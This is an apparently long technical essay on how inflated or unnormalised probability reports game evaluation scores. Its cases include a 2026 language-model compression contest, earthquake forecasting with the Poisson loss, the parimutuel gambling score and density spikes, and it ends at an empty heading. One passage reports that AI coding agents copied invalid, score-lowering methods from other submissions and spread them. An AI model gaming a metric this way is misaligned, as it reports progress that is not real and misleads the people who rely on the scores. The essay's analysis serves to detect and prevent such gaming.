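The most popular addition was an n-gram cache, a running count of which tokens have followed which short sequences. If "New" has appeared ten times, eight times before "York" and twice before "Jersey", the cache gives "York" a probability of 0.8 and "Jersey" 0.2 after the next "New". The idea is sound, because web pages are repetitive and the counts come only from text that the model has already been scored on.

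The problem came from how entrants stored the counts. There are too many possible sequences to give each its own row, so the cache uses two tables, each with a fixed number of buckets. A hash function assigns each context (the last few tokens) to a bucket in the first table, and the cache adds 1 to that bucket's count. It does the same in the second table for the context together with the token that followed. To estimate the probability of a candidate token, the cache divides the count in the bucket for the context plus that candidate by the count in the bucket for the context.

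When there are more sequences than buckets, unrelated sequences share a bucket, and their counts add up. Suppose each table has 4 million buckets and the cache has processed 40 million tokens. Every token adds 1 to each table, so the average bucket in either table holds a count of about 10. The bucket for a context that has occurred once before then holds about 11, 1 from the context itself and 10 from other sequences. The bucket for the pair that occurred also holds about 11, so the token that followed last time gets an estimate of about 1. But the bucket for a pair that has never occurred still holds about 10, so each of the other 1,023 tokens gets about 10/11, or 0.91.

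The reported probabilities sum to about 931. Whatever token comes next, its reported probability is roughly 0.91 or more, so the loss is at most about 0.14 bits. Dividing each one by this total would give the favoured token a probability of 0.00107 and every other token 0.00098, and the loss would be close to 10 bits.

Smaller tables make this worse. In the extreme case, each table has a single bucket that holds the number of tokens seen so far. The ratio is then exactly 1 for every candidate, so the total mass is 1,024 and the measured loss is 0 bits. Renormalising gives a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, with a loss of 10 bits per token, or about 4.2 bits per byte. An entrant who chose the table size by its score could end up preferring crowded tables.

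Entrants blended the cache's estimate with the network's, often giving the cache more weight where the network's prediction was uncertain. For example, a commit linked from the pull request *Record* (2026) raised the cache's weight from about 0.05 to 0.60 as the entropy of the network's prediction increased. This is reasonable if the cache's probabilities are valid, but if they are inflated, it applies the inflation where it can lower the loss most. If the network gives the correct token 0.01 and the cache gives it 0.91, a weight of 0.60 on the cache produces 0.55, and the loss drops from 6.6 bits to 0.9.

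### What normalising did to the scores

On 27 March 2026 the participant AnirudhRahul reran an entry by Idan3011 (2026), pull request #972, which claimed 0.3922 bits per byte. Its author had tried to get this right and had labelled the score "normalized n-gram". The code already collected the counts for all 1,024 candidate tokens, and then computed

(count for the candidate + β × network's probability) ÷ (count for the context + β)

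where β is a constant that sets how much the network matters. This sums to 1 only if the candidates' counts add up to the context's count. With shared buckets they add up to more. AnirudhRahul replaced the context's count with the sum of the candidates' counts, and in pull request #978 the score came out at 1.5134. The network alone had scored 1.1478, so the cache had made the predictions worse. Idan3011 closed the original the same day.

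The table sets this beside three other cases from the pull requests, all in bits per byte.

| Pull request | Without the addition | With inflated probabilities | With valid probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| #900 | 1.1745 | 0.1156 | – |
| #972, corrected in #978 | 1.1478 | 0.3922 | 1.5134 |
| #1147 | 1.130 | 0.020 (invented counts) | 4.10 |
| #1905 | 1.083 | 1.032 | 1.121 |

A participant who reimplemented #900's method found that it raised the mean sum of the probabilities from 1 to about 818. If the vocabulary was the baseline's 1,024 tokens, tokens got an average probability of about 0.8. Dividing each probability by 818 to correct for this would add 9.7 bits to the loss on each token, or about 4 bits per byte.

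The 4.10 in #1147 is close to the 4.2 that a uniform guess over 1,024 tokens would score, so after normalisation the reported probabilities contained almost nothing of what the network had learned. In the same pull request, invented counts scored 0.020, better than the 0.1156 in #900. Because the counts were invented, that score can't reflect knowledge of the text.

The contest's participants did these analyses themselves. OpenAI independently reproduced the entries on its record leaderboard, but this would not have exposed the fault, because rerunning the same code only confirms that it produces the same number. Entrants had chosen the blending weights to suit inflated estimates, and retuning could always recover the network's own score by setting the cache's weight to zero. The corrected score of 1.5134 therefore shows that the claimed gain was false, but not that a valid cache is useless.

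### Spreading a token's probability over its bytes

Pull request #1905 concerns a different error with the same result. Some entrants wanted to combine the network with PPM-D, a classical compression method that predicts one byte at a time from counts of earlier bytes. The network predicts whole tokens, so they had to convert its token probabilities into byte probabilities. If a token of n bytes had probability p, they gave each of its bytes the probability p^(1/n). The product of these byte probabilities is p, so the score is correct for the network alone.

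The error affects the score only when PPM-D is blended in. Suppose a vocabulary has four two-byte tokens, each with a probability of 0.25 and a different first byte, so that the first byte determines the second. The true loss is 2 bits per token. The conversion gives each byte 0.5, so the probabilities of the four possible first bytes sum to 2. If PPM-D makes the same predictions as the network, it gives the first byte 0.25 and the second byte 1. An equal blend gives 0.375 and 0.75, whose product is 0.281, so the loss is 1.83 bits whichever token occurs. The score improves by 0.17 bits per token even though PPM-D has added no information.

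leon2k2k2k explains that the valid conversion adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with the same bytes. In the example, this gives the network a probability of 0.25 for the first byte and 1 for the second. Blending with PPM-D then leaves the loss at 2 bits. The invalid conversion had given the network too low a probability for the second byte, so PPM-D's correct prediction of that byte appeared to improve on the network's.

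#1905 appeared to improve the score only modestly, from 1.083 to 1.032, which makes this kind of error harder to notice than one that produces a score of 0.1. With a valid distribution, the mixture scored 1.121, worse than without PPM-D. Leon2k2k2k argues that a good language model is already nearly calibrated, and that the repeated phrases PPM-D predicts well are mostly ones the network also predicts well. Only a component that is right where the network's predictions are uncertain could add much. The final record entry does include one small n-gram component, in a valid form.

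Paudel and Sheshappanavar concluded that n-gram blending had improved even competitive entries. Among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, those with n-gram backoff (a cache that falls back to shorter contexts when a longer one has no match) averaged 0.080 bits per byte better than the rest, the largest advantage of any technique. But entrants reported most of the scores themselves, and only 61 of the 1,478 came from the verified leaderboard. The paper also describes no check that the probabilities summed to 1. It excluded 48 scores below 0.9, which Paudel and Sheshappanavar suspected of leaking validation data. That cutoff would remove the 0.3922 in #972, although leakage was not its actual fault, and would miss the 1.032 in #1905. Inflated probabilities could account for much of the advantage they measured.

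### The ruling, and how the error spread

The organisers banned n-gram caching retroactively on 27 March, according to the entrant Maio's *Return to the Competition*. His own cache entry, at 0.9642, went from celebrated to "at risk" in a day. According to a participant's review note on *Record*, the entries hashed the target token, the one to be predicted, into the lookup key, which the organisers ruled illegal in the discussion of #779. The note reports ten closed pull requests.

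That ground is closely related to the failure of normalisation. Any model's probability for a token depends on which token it is, so using the target in a lookup is harmless if the code does the same lookup for every other candidate and divides by the total. If the code looks up only the target, the numbers can grow without limit.

The contest started without a complete set of rules. Participants later wrote down four conditions in issue #1017. The reported probabilities may depend only on earlier tokens, they must form a distribution that sums to 1, the model must be scored on a passage before learning from it, and each token counts once. The byte mixtures came after this and still did not sum to 1, which suggests that the people who submitted them did not see the error in their formula.

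Nothing in these cases suggests that anyone planned to cheat. Idan3011 believed the score was normalised and withdrew it within hours of the correction, and the p^(1/n) formula looks right until something else is added to the blend. The authors all saw their scores keep falling and took that for progress.

AI coding agents, which the vast majority of submitters mentioned using, made this worse. According to OpenAI, when submissions outside the guidelines produced unusually strong scores, other agents sometimes copied the ideas and continued with the same invalid approach. At times hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, too many to inspect by hand, so OpenAI built a bot on Codex, its coding agent, to flag entries for human review. A contest like this is an optimiser, because each new entry starts from whatever currently scores best, and an error that lowers the score gets copied in the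 same way as a real improvement.

### Checking the sum

The obvious remedy is to compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary at some positions and check that they sum to one. This takes about a thousand times as much compute per position as looking up one probability, but a few positions would be enough to reveal a mean sum of 818.

The sum has to include the probabilities that the scorer could use, which may come from different distributions. One n-gram entry read the next token before predicting it and turned on a switch only if that token continued a word. Suppose that with the switch off, the network gives a total of 0.5 to tokens that continue a word and 0.5 to tokens that start one, and that turning it on changes these totals to 0.7 and 0.3. Each distribution sums to 1 and would pass a simple check, but the scorer uses a probability from the 0.7 when the word continues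 and from the 0.5 when a new one starts. The probabilities it could use therefore sum to 1.2. A reliable check substitutes each possible token for the real one, reruns the prediction and adds up the probabilities given to the substituted tokens.

The same test also catches a method called SLOT, which tunes a small set of extra parameters on each window of text and then scores the model on those same tokens. Its outputs come from a softmax, so they sum to 1 at any fixed setting of the parameters. Maio scored 0.7406 with it. Another participant had already shown, in #1240, that changing one target token altered the predictions at other positions, so the method was using the answers. When Maio restricted the tuning to earlier text, the score was 1.1775. He calls this a small gain, but he reports a lower, and therefore better, score of 1.1602 for the same model without SLOT.

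Organisers can also normalise the probabilities themselves. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can build other AI systems, a trusted program takes the submitted model's logits, applies the softmax and computes the loss on the same 4,285,636 tokens for every run. The entrant can't bypass the softmax because it runs in the organisers' code. The program must also withhold each token until it has received the logits for that token, because otherwise a submission could raise the logit of the right answer.

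(The Poisson loss for earthquake forecasts, the subject of the next section, charges for total mass directly, so it needs no separate check of the sum.)

### Encoding and decoding the text

A stricter remedy is to require actual compression. The entrant's program has to compress the validation text into a file, and a second copy of the program, without access to the text, has to recover it from the file. The score is the size of the file.

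Arithmetic coding makes this possible with almost no added length. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible token, with widths equal to their probabilities. It takes the slice for the token that occurs, divides that slice in the same way for the next token, and so on. It finally writes a number inside the last slice. The decoder runs the same model, draws the same slices and finds the one that contains the number at each step. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) gives the length of the code as the total log loss in bits, rounded up, plus 1, so the overhead is less than 2 bits for the entire text.

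Inflated probabilities can't make a decodable file shorter. Slices with a total width of 931 don't fit into an interval of width 1. If they overlap, the decoder can't tell which token the number stands for. If the encoder shrinks them to fit, each token takes an extra 9.9 bits, and the file's length matches the true loss. With the single-bucket cache's reported probabilities, the decoder would have to reconstruct the whole validation set from a file of almost no length.

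Decoding also enforces the other conditions. The decoder doesn't have the next token yet, so it can't use a switch that reads that token or tune parameters on it. A program that converts the text to lower case would return the wrong text.

Decoding would not catch a model that had memorised the validation text. On the last day of the contest, several entries scored as low as 1.043, against 1.0576 for the record at the time. A widely copied script had started the training data at document 10,000, although the validation set ran up to document 49,999, so 80% of the validation documents had been in training. Most entrants had inherited the script without knowing about the overlap. Their models would have encoded and decoded the text correctly, because their probabilities were normalised and depended only on earlier tokens. These entries instead violated the assumption that the reporter doesn't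 know the outcome.

The main practical obstacle is time. An ordinary evaluation can process many positions at once because the whole text is available, but a decoder must finish one token before it starts the next. Both copies must also compute exactly the same probabilities, which parallel hardware doesn't guarantee. Organisers could reduce the time by decoding only a few random passages and giving the decoder the text that precedes each one.

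### Scoring models from samples alone

The third remedy replaces reported probabilities with samples from the model, which the organisers compare with real data. Each sample is a single outcome, so a model can't produce "York" more often without producing something else less often, and the frequencies always sum to one.

A loss computed from samples still has to be proper, and the simplest such losses are not. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2023) considers the squared distance between the outcome frequencies in n samples from a model and the true probabilities. The expected loss is the squared distance between the model's own probabilities and the true ones, plus the variance of the sampled frequencies, which a model can reduce by becoming more predictable. If a coin lands heads 10% of the time and n is 10, the model with the lowest expected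 loss produces heads only 5.6% of the time.

They correct this by estimating the extra variance from the samples and subtracting it. The resulting loss needs only two draws from the model and two from the real source, however many possible outcomes there are. With a single real outcome, as for the next token of a text, a version of the Brier score still works:

loss = (1 if the model's two draws agree, otherwise 0) − (number of draws that match the real token)

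On average, this equals Brier's original score minus 1. Suppose the real token is "a" 70% of the time and "b" otherwise. A model that samples in those proportions has an expected loss of −0.58, while one that always produces "a" has an expected loss of −0.40. The loss on any single token is very noisy, but a contest could average it over millions of tokens.

The log loss is harder to estimate from draws. Kimpara and colleagues prove that a fixed number of draws can give an unbiased estimate of a loss only if the loss is a polynomial in the model's probabilities, and that the number of draws must be at least the polynomial's degree. The logarithm isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of draws can give an unbiased estimate of cross-entropy.

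The way round this is to make the number of draws random. Let it follow a Poisson distribution with mean α, and let T be the number of draws that miss the real token. The estimate is

Σ T(T − 1)…(T − k + 1) ÷ (k αᵏ), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The k-th term averages (1 − p)ᵏ/k, where p is the model's probability for the real token, and these averages add up to −ln p. For any finite sample, the terms with k above T are zero, so the sum stops at k = T.

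This estimator is correct on average but can mislead in practice. Suppose α is 10 and all ten of the model's draws miss. The estimate is 1.91 nats, yet if p is 0.001 the true loss is 6.91. Occasional very large estimates make up the difference, but an evaluation with few draws may never produce one. In the experiments of Kimpara and colleagues, the estimator consistently underestimated the true loss. Parameter Golf entrants competed over differences of 0.001 bits per byte, so it would have needed an enormous number of samples there.

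Researchers already use a less careful sample-based method, generative perplexity, as the usual measure for diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. The score is computed from the probability that a fixed language model, such as GPT-2, gives to each token of the generated text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, argue that this measure is unsound, even with the usual added check that the text is varied enough. It rewards any text that is predictable to the scoring model, and a huge number of predictable texts are poor. The samples come from a normalised distribution, but the loss never compares them with real text, so a generator can lower it by producing text that is less like what people write.

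## Earthquake forecasts: what the Poisson loss checks and what it misses

Seismologists forecast earthquake rates, which don't have to sum to 1. A model may forecast 0.3 earthquakes in a region next week, or 30, and dividing each forecast by its total would remove that difference. The loss therefore has to discourage inflated rates without relying on normalisation.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) is an international initiative that compares models by how well they forecast future earthquakes. In its original format, the organisers divide a region into cells (8,993 for Italy, each a tenth of a degree on a side). Each model gives an expected number of earthquakes above some magnitude for each cell in a given period. Nearly all the observed counts are zero. CSEP compares models by the sum of the Poisson log-likelihoods of these counts. *Enhancing the statistical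 evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) examines this practice.

Scoring forecasts on future earthquakes ensures that the forecaster doesn't know the outcome. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), a review, contrasts these prospective tests with retrospective ones, which use past earthquakes that the modellers may already know about. Large earthquakes are rare, so researchers often compromise with a pseudo-prospective test, which uses past data but hides everything after each forecast's date from the model. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) describes a recent example.

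### The loss and its minimum

The Poisson distribution describes events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the rate is r, the chance of exactly k events is e⁻ʳrᵏ/k!, and minus its logarithm is

r − k ln r + ln k!

The report can't change the last term, so the Poisson loss drops it and keeps r − k ln r.

If the counts have a true mean μ, the expected loss is r − μ ln r, and its slope is 1 − μ/r. The slope is negative when r is below μ and positive when r is above it, so the expected loss is lowest only at r = μ. This holds even if the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution, because the count enters the loss only as a multiple of ln r, so the expected loss depends only on the mean count. Brehmer and colleagues call the loss strictly consistent for the expected count, which is the counterpart of strict propriety when the report is a mean. They stress that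 its link with the Poisson distribution is purely formal. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) had already worked out the underlying theory for events scattered over space and time.

Suppose a modeller whose total is right multiplies every rate by s. For each earthquake expected, the loss changes by

s − 1 − ln s

which is positive for every s except 1. With s = 4, the logarithm saves 1.39 nats per earthquake, but the first term rises by 3, so the modeller loses 1.61. Dividing every rate by 4 saves 0.75 on the first term and costs 1.39 on the second, a net loss of 0.64. Scaling up does pay if the original rates were too low, but only until the total matches the number of earthquakes that really occur, and that is better calibration.

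A rate of zero is dangerous. It costs nothing while the cell stays quiet, and the loss becomes infinite at the first earthquake.

### The total and the shares

For a whole grid, the loss is the sum over cells. Write R for the sum of the rates and K for the total number of earthquakes, and let q꜀ = r꜀/R be the share of the forecast that falls in cell c. Since ln r꜀ = ln R + ln q꜀,

Σ (r꜀ − k꜀ ln r꜀) = (R − K ln R) − Σ k꜀ ln q꜀

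The bracket is a Poisson loss on the total, and the remaining sum is a cross-entropy on the shares, with one term for each earthquake. The loss therefore scores the forecast number of earthquakes separately from their forecast locations. A model can inflate the total but not the shares, which sum to 1 by construction. However, the Poisson loss on the total is lowest, on average, when the forecast total equals the true mean.

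If three cells have forecast rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the only earthquake occurs in the first, the Poisson loss is 0.4 − ln 0.2 = 2.009. The total rate of 0.4 contributes 0.4 − ln 0.4 = 1.316, and the first cell's one-half share of that total contributes −ln 0.5 = 0.693.

If no earthquake occurs, the cross-entropy has no terms and the loss is R. A quiet week therefore can't show whether a model puts its earthquakes in the right places, and the model with the lowest total always has the lowest loss. CSEP's standard checks are divided in a similar way. *The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025), which presents open-source forecasting software, lists a number test, a spatial test and a magnitude test among those in CSEP's toolkit, pyCSEP.

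### Reports that need not sum to one

The same formula works when exactly one of several outcomes must occur, as with the next token of a text. Then K is always 1. Subtract 1 from the loss, so that normalised reports get their ordinary log loss, and it becomes

total mass − 1 − ln(report for the outcome that occurred)

If outcome i has true probability pᵢ, the split gives an expected loss of

(R − 1 − ln R) − Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

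The bracket is never negative, because ln R is at most R − 1, and it is zero only at R = 1. The second part is the expected log loss of the normalised reports, which is lowest when they equal the true probabilities. So even a model that may report any positive numbers does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. Under this loss, the crowded Parameter Golf cache's total of 931 would lower the loss by ln 931, or 6.8 nats, but raise it by 930.

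The scorer can also choose the scale. If all the reports are multiplied by s, the loss becomes sR − 1 − ln s − ln rᵢ. The best s is 1/R, whichever outcome occurred, and at that value the loss is −ln(rᵢ/R), the ordinary log loss after normalisation. Normalising therefore gives each prediction its own best scale. If the scorer instead uses the best single scale for the whole test set, the average loss is higher by ln(average R) − average(ln R), which is zero only if every prediction has the same total R.

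The drawback of this protection is that the loss is no longer local, since it depends on the total as well as the report for the outcome that occurred. No local loss could provide this protection. If the loss depended only on the report for the actual outcome, its expectation would be a sum of separate terms, pᵢ times some function of rᵢ, and the same value of rᵢ would minimise each term whatever pᵢ was. For an earthquake grid, the total is easy to compute because modellers submit a forecast for every cell. For a language model, the scorer again has to add up the reports for the whole vocabulary.

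### Five models of Italian earthquakes

Brehmer and colleagues applied the Poisson loss to five models from Italy's operational forecasting system and related research. LM and FCM are aftershock models, in which each earthquake raises the rate of later ones nearby. LG is a different type of short-term model, and SMA and LRWA are weighted averages of those three. Each day from April 2005 to May 2020, every model forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each cell over the next seven days. This produced 5,514 overlapping periods and almost 50 million pairs of a forecast and a count.

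The table gives the average Poisson loss per seven-day period, summed over cells, and the average squared error on the same forecasts. The last column gives what seismologists call the information gain per earthquake, which is the difference in Poisson loss from LM divided by the number of earthquakes instead of the number of periods.

| Model | Poisson loss | Squared error | LM's gain per earthquake |
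|---|---|---|---|
| LRWA | 2.69 | 0.8421 | −0.053 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 | 0 |
| SMA | 2.73 | 0.8437 | 0.061 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 | 0.253 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 | 0.925 |

The split between total and shares helps explain LM's results. LM issues the highest totals of the five, so it usually has the worst loss in quiet periods, when the loss equals the total. It often has the best loss in periods with earthquakes, and those periods affect the average more. FCM issues the lowest totals and usually has the worst loss when earthquakes occur.

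The researchers also made two rescaled versions of LM, one with every rate multiplied by 4 and one with every rate divided by 4. They recalibrated each forecast with the best remap that keeps the rates in order, then split the loss into a penalty for miscalibration and a reduction for telling cells and days apart. Rescaling greatly increased the penalty and left the reduction unchanged. The same method showed that the original LM was well calibrated and that LG was weak mainly at telling cases apart. FCM, LG and SMA often fell outside the range that chance would explain.

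LM and LRWA swap ranks between the two losses because, although both losses are lowest at the true mean, they weight errors differently. Suppose one cell has a true rate of 0.001 and a model reports a tenth of that, while a second cell has a true rate of 0.5 and the model reports 0.45. The error in the second cell counts about 3,000 times as much as the error in the first under squared error, but about twice as much under the Poisson loss. Brehmer and colleagues prefer the Poisson loss for this reason, since decisions about damaging earthquakes depend on small expected numbers.

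The gap between 2.69 and 2.71 is weak evidence that one model is better than the other. Each earthquake falls in seven overlapping periods, so the 1,834 earthquakes in the calculation are only 262 distinct ones, and a few sequences dominate. Brehmer and colleagues used the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average daily difference in loss with its variability and allows for the overlap. They found no significant difference between LRWA and LM (p = 0.12), or between LM and either SMA or FCM, but LG was clearly worse than every other model.

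CSEP's own test, the T-test, ranks models identically but gets the uncertainty wrong because it estimates variability only from cells where earthquakes occurred, leaves out the part of the loss that comes from the totals, and ignores dependence in space and time. Brehmer and colleagues checked both tests on two artificial forecasters of equal skill. Each day, a random draw gave one of them FCM's forecast and the other LG's. Over 400 repetitions, the Diebold–Mariano test's p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a valid test's should be, but the T-test's were not.

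### A correct mean with the wrong probabilities

Earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so they cluster, and their counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Statisticians call such counts overdispersed. As an extreme example, suppose a cell has no earthquakes in 90% of weeks and ten in the other 10%. The mean is 1, so the best report is r = 1. A Poisson distribution with that rate puts the chance of a week with no earthquakes at 37% instead of 90%, and the chance of a week with ten at one in ten million instead of 10%.

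No other rate would lower the expected loss. A seismologist who understands the swarms and one who believes earthquakes occur steadily at one a week would submit the same rate and receive the same loss every week. Neither has gamed the loss, because the rate they report is an accurate mean. But a reader would be wrong to take that rate as a full description of the risk. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) describes the same limitation in squared error, which is proper but not strictly proper for full distributions, because many distributions share a mean.

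This becomes a practical problem when a test does assume Poisson counts. CSEP's number test checks whether the observed total is plausible under the forecast. In the swarm cell, a forecaster with the correct mean would fail badly in one week out of ten, because a Poisson distribution with rate 1 gives ten or more earthquakes a probability of about one in nine million. Brehmer and colleagues object that such tests check two hypotheses at once, that the expected counts are right and that the counts are Poisson, so a failure doesn't show which is wrong. A model can also pass these tests and still be worse than a model that fails them.

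For fitting a model, on the other hand, the indifference to everything but the mean is an advantage. In *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984) studied what happens when a statistician maximises a likelihood from the wrong family of distributions. Suppose the formula for the mean is correct but the rest of the distribution may not be. The estimated mean still converges to the true one, whatever the true distribution, if and only if the chosen family has the form

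exp(A(m) + B(k) + C(m)k)

where m is the mean and k the observation. The Poisson distribution fits, with A = −m, B = −ln k! and C = ln m. So does the normal distribution with a fixed variance, which leads to squared error.

This form is enough because the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to m is A′(m) + C′(m)k, a straight line in k, so its average depends on the data only through their mean μ. If the family were correct, with mean m, the average slope at m would be zero, which forces A′(m) = −mC′(m). The average slope is therefore C′(m)(μ − m), which is zero only at m = μ. If the slope were curved in k, spreading the counts out without changing their mean would shift the estimate. The estimate can then be far from the mean. Under absolute error, for example, the best report is the median, which is zero in the swarm cell.

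A companion paper in the same issue, *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods: Applications to Poisson Models* (1984), shows that Poisson models with specification errors can be estimated without specifying the distribution of those errors. But the usual standard error formula assumes Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean. In the swarm cell, the mean is 1 and the variance is 9. After 100 weeks, the formula gives the estimated mean a standard error of 0.1, when it should be 0.3.

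To forecast the probabilities as well, a model has to report more than a rate. The common choice is the negative binomial distribution, which adds a dispersion parameter α and has variance m + αm². The distribution becomes Poisson as α shrinks to zero. With α fixed, it has the form the theorem requires, so a wrong α doesn't spoil the estimate of the mean. *The EEPAS Model Revisited* notes that pyCSEP can run the number test and the likelihood test with either distribution, and gives earthquake clustering as the reason for the negative binomial version.

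The table below compares several distributions with a mean of 1 for the swarm cell. The last column is the expected log loss on the full distribution, with the ln k! term restored.

| Distribution | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 90% | 10% | 0.325 |
| Poisson, rate 1 | 37% | 0.00001% | 2.510 |
| Negative binomial, α = 32 | 90% | 0.2% | 0.708 |
| Poisson with rate 0 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 90% | 1.3% | 0.533 |

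The value α = 32 has the highest likelihood. It gets quiet weeks right but spreads the remaining probability over every count from 1 upwards, and it implies a variance of 33, far above the true 9. So a value for the spread can fit better without being correct. The model in the last row treats the rate itself as uncertain, and does better because its structure is roughly right.

Such mixtures arise in Bayesian models. *Proper posterior prediction scores*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package inlabru, shows how to score one. The forecaster averages the Poisson probability of the observed count over all the plausible rates, then takes the logarithm. If the forecaster instead averaged the Poisson loss over those rates, a model could exploit the score. The average of ln r is never above the logarithm of the average rate, so a forecaster could lower the averaged loss,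 whatever the counts, by pretending to know the rate exactly. The documentation shows that averaging squared error has the same defect.

Seismologists can also ask for simulations instead of rates. A model supplies many synthetic catalogues of future earthquakes, and a scorer uses them to work out the distribution of counts in any cell or group of cells. Nandan and colleagues used five million catalogues in one 2019 study. Simulations also help detect whether earthquakes tend to occur together in neighbouring cells, which no cell-by-cell loss can do. In *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules*, Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2021) construct proper scores from summary statistics of simulated catalogues, including measures of clustering. These scores work for any model that can produce simulations, even if nobody can write down its likelihood.

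### The gambling score

Some CSEP comparisons score only whether a cell had at least one earthquake. For grid forecasts, the organisers assumed Poisson counts and calculated that probability from the stated rate r as 1 − e⁻ʳ. In the swarm cell, this turns a correct mean of 1 into a 63% chance of an earthquake, when the true chance is 10%. A modeller graded on this event alone would do best to state a rate of 0.105, about a tenth of the true mean, so a modeller can't do well on both this score and the Poisson loss with the same rate.

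One score for these yes-or-no forecasts, the parimutuel gambling score, rewarded misreporting even when the probabilities themselves were right. It treats the models as gamblers. In each cell, every model stakes one unit, putting its probability p on an earthquake and 1 − p on none. The models then share the whole pool in proportion to what they staked on the actual outcome. If p̄ is the average of all the models' probabilities, a model gains p/p̄ − 1 when an earthquake occurs and (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 when none does. With a true probability p*, its expected gain is

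(p − p̄)(p* − p̄) ÷ (p̄(1 − p̄))

The scheme was attractive in practice because it needed no likelihood, could rank simple alarms alongside probabilities, and did not require every model to forecast every cell. But Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that it is proper only when exactly two models compete directly. In that case the expected gain is proportional to the difference in their expected Brier scores, so the model closer to the true probability has the higher expected gain.

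With a third model, an honest report can score worse than a false one. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and three models report 0, 0.001 and 0.003. Over a thousand such cells, the model that reports 0 gains 0.33 units on average, the correct model gains 0.08, and the model that reports 0.003 loses 0.42. Almost every cell has no earthquake, and in those cells what the third model bet on an earthquake goes mostly to the model that bet most heavily against one. When an earthquake does occur, the first model loses only its stake of one unit, whereas its log loss would be infinite.

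A model can score better by reporting less than the truth when the other models' reports are too high on average, and by reporting more when they are too low. If that average stays the same, adding models widens the range of false reports that score better than the truth.

Having two models doesn't prevent gaming if each is scored separately by bets against a common reference and the organisers then compare the winnings. If the true probability is 0.001 and the reference probability is 0.004, reporting zero gives the best expected score. Serafini and colleagues found that a 2014 comparison of global forecasts had ranked models this way.

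They simulated the consequences with 10,000 cells, each with a true probability of 0.001. One model reported that value and the other reported a third of it. The reference value for the gambling score was 0.005. A score counted as favoring one model only if a confidence interval for the difference between the models' scores excluded zero.

| Score | Prefers the true model | Prefers its rival | No preference |
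|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| Log | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| Gambling, against the reference | 0% | 33% | 67% |

Ten thousand cells contain about ten earthquakes on average, which is too few for tests using the proper scores to give a clear result most of the time, though the clear results are almost never wrong. When the rival's lower value was the true one, the gambling score favored it 99% of the time, compared with 15% for the proper scores. The gambling score's rate is higher only because it is biased towards the lower forecast, even when that forecast is wrong.

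A more realistic simulation used an actual five-year forecast for Italy as the truth and compared it with copies in which every probability was scaled up or down by the same factor. When the pool included a third model whose probabilities were five times too high, both versions of the gambling score ranked every copy that understated the risk above the truth. Serafini and colleagues warn that one can change the ranking of two models by changing a third. They recommend the Brier or log score instead, because each depends only on a model's own forecast and the outcome.

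Their answer to the problem of missing cells is less convincing. They suggest that average Brier scores can compare two models even if the models cover entirely different cells, because each average measures the distance from a perfect forecast. But a modeller free to choose the cells could get the better score by forecasting where earthquakes almost never happen, just as a rain forecaster could by choosing a desert.

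## The 2005 predictive uncertainty contest: narrow spikes in a density forecast

Tokens and earthquake counts are discrete, so a forecaster can give each outcome its own probability, which never exceeds 1. A temperature can take any value in a range, and the chance of any exact value is zero. The forecaster therefore reports a density, which here is probability per degree. The density must integrate to 1, but it can be arbitrarily high in a spike that is narrow enough.

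This means that log loss on a density has no lower bound. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of 3.99 at its centre, so an outcome there gives a loss of −1.38 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the density is 399 and the loss is −5.99. It is easy to overlook that a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Lightning UQ Box's documentation page *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, for example, describes the values of a Gaussian distribution as lying between 0 and 1.

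A negative loss isn't suspicious in itself, because its value depends on the units. Switching from metres to millimetres divides every density by 1,000 and adds 6.91 nats to every forecaster's loss, which leaves the differences between forecasters unchanged.

### A spike on a repeated value

Suppose that 5% of the recorded values in a data set are exactly 0.5, perhaps because someone filled in missing readings with a default. A forecaster starts with a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. She then takes 5% of the probability evenly from the whole range and puts it in a spike of width w around 0.5. The density at 0.5 becomes 0.95 + 0.05/w, and everywhere else it falls to 0.95. Her average loss changes by

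−0.05 ln(0.95 + 0.05/w) − 0.95 ln 0.95

The second term is a fixed cost of 0.049 nats. The first term is the saving, which depends on the width.

| Width of spike | Density at 0.5 | Change in average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.95 | −0.04 |
| 0.001 | 51 | −0.15 |
| 0.000001 | 50,001 | −0.49 |
| 0.0000000000002 | 250 billion | −1.26 |

Once the spike is narrow, making it ten times narrower lowers the loss by another 0.115 nats, and this can be repeated without limit. The forecaster has learnt that 0.5 is common, and putting 5% of the probability there describes the data better. Narrowing the spike further doesn't improve that description, so the extra reduction in loss is gaming. Her forecasts for the other 95% of cases are slightly worse than they were without the spike.

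She doesn't need to know how often the value repeats. At the smallest width in the table, a spike holding only a millionth of the probability would still lower the loss by 0.77 nats on a case that hits the value, and would raise it by about a millionth of a nat on each of the others. She could put such spikes on a thousand candidate values without knowing whether any would come up, and the loss on a case that missed them all would rise by only about 0.001 nats.

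### What entrants did

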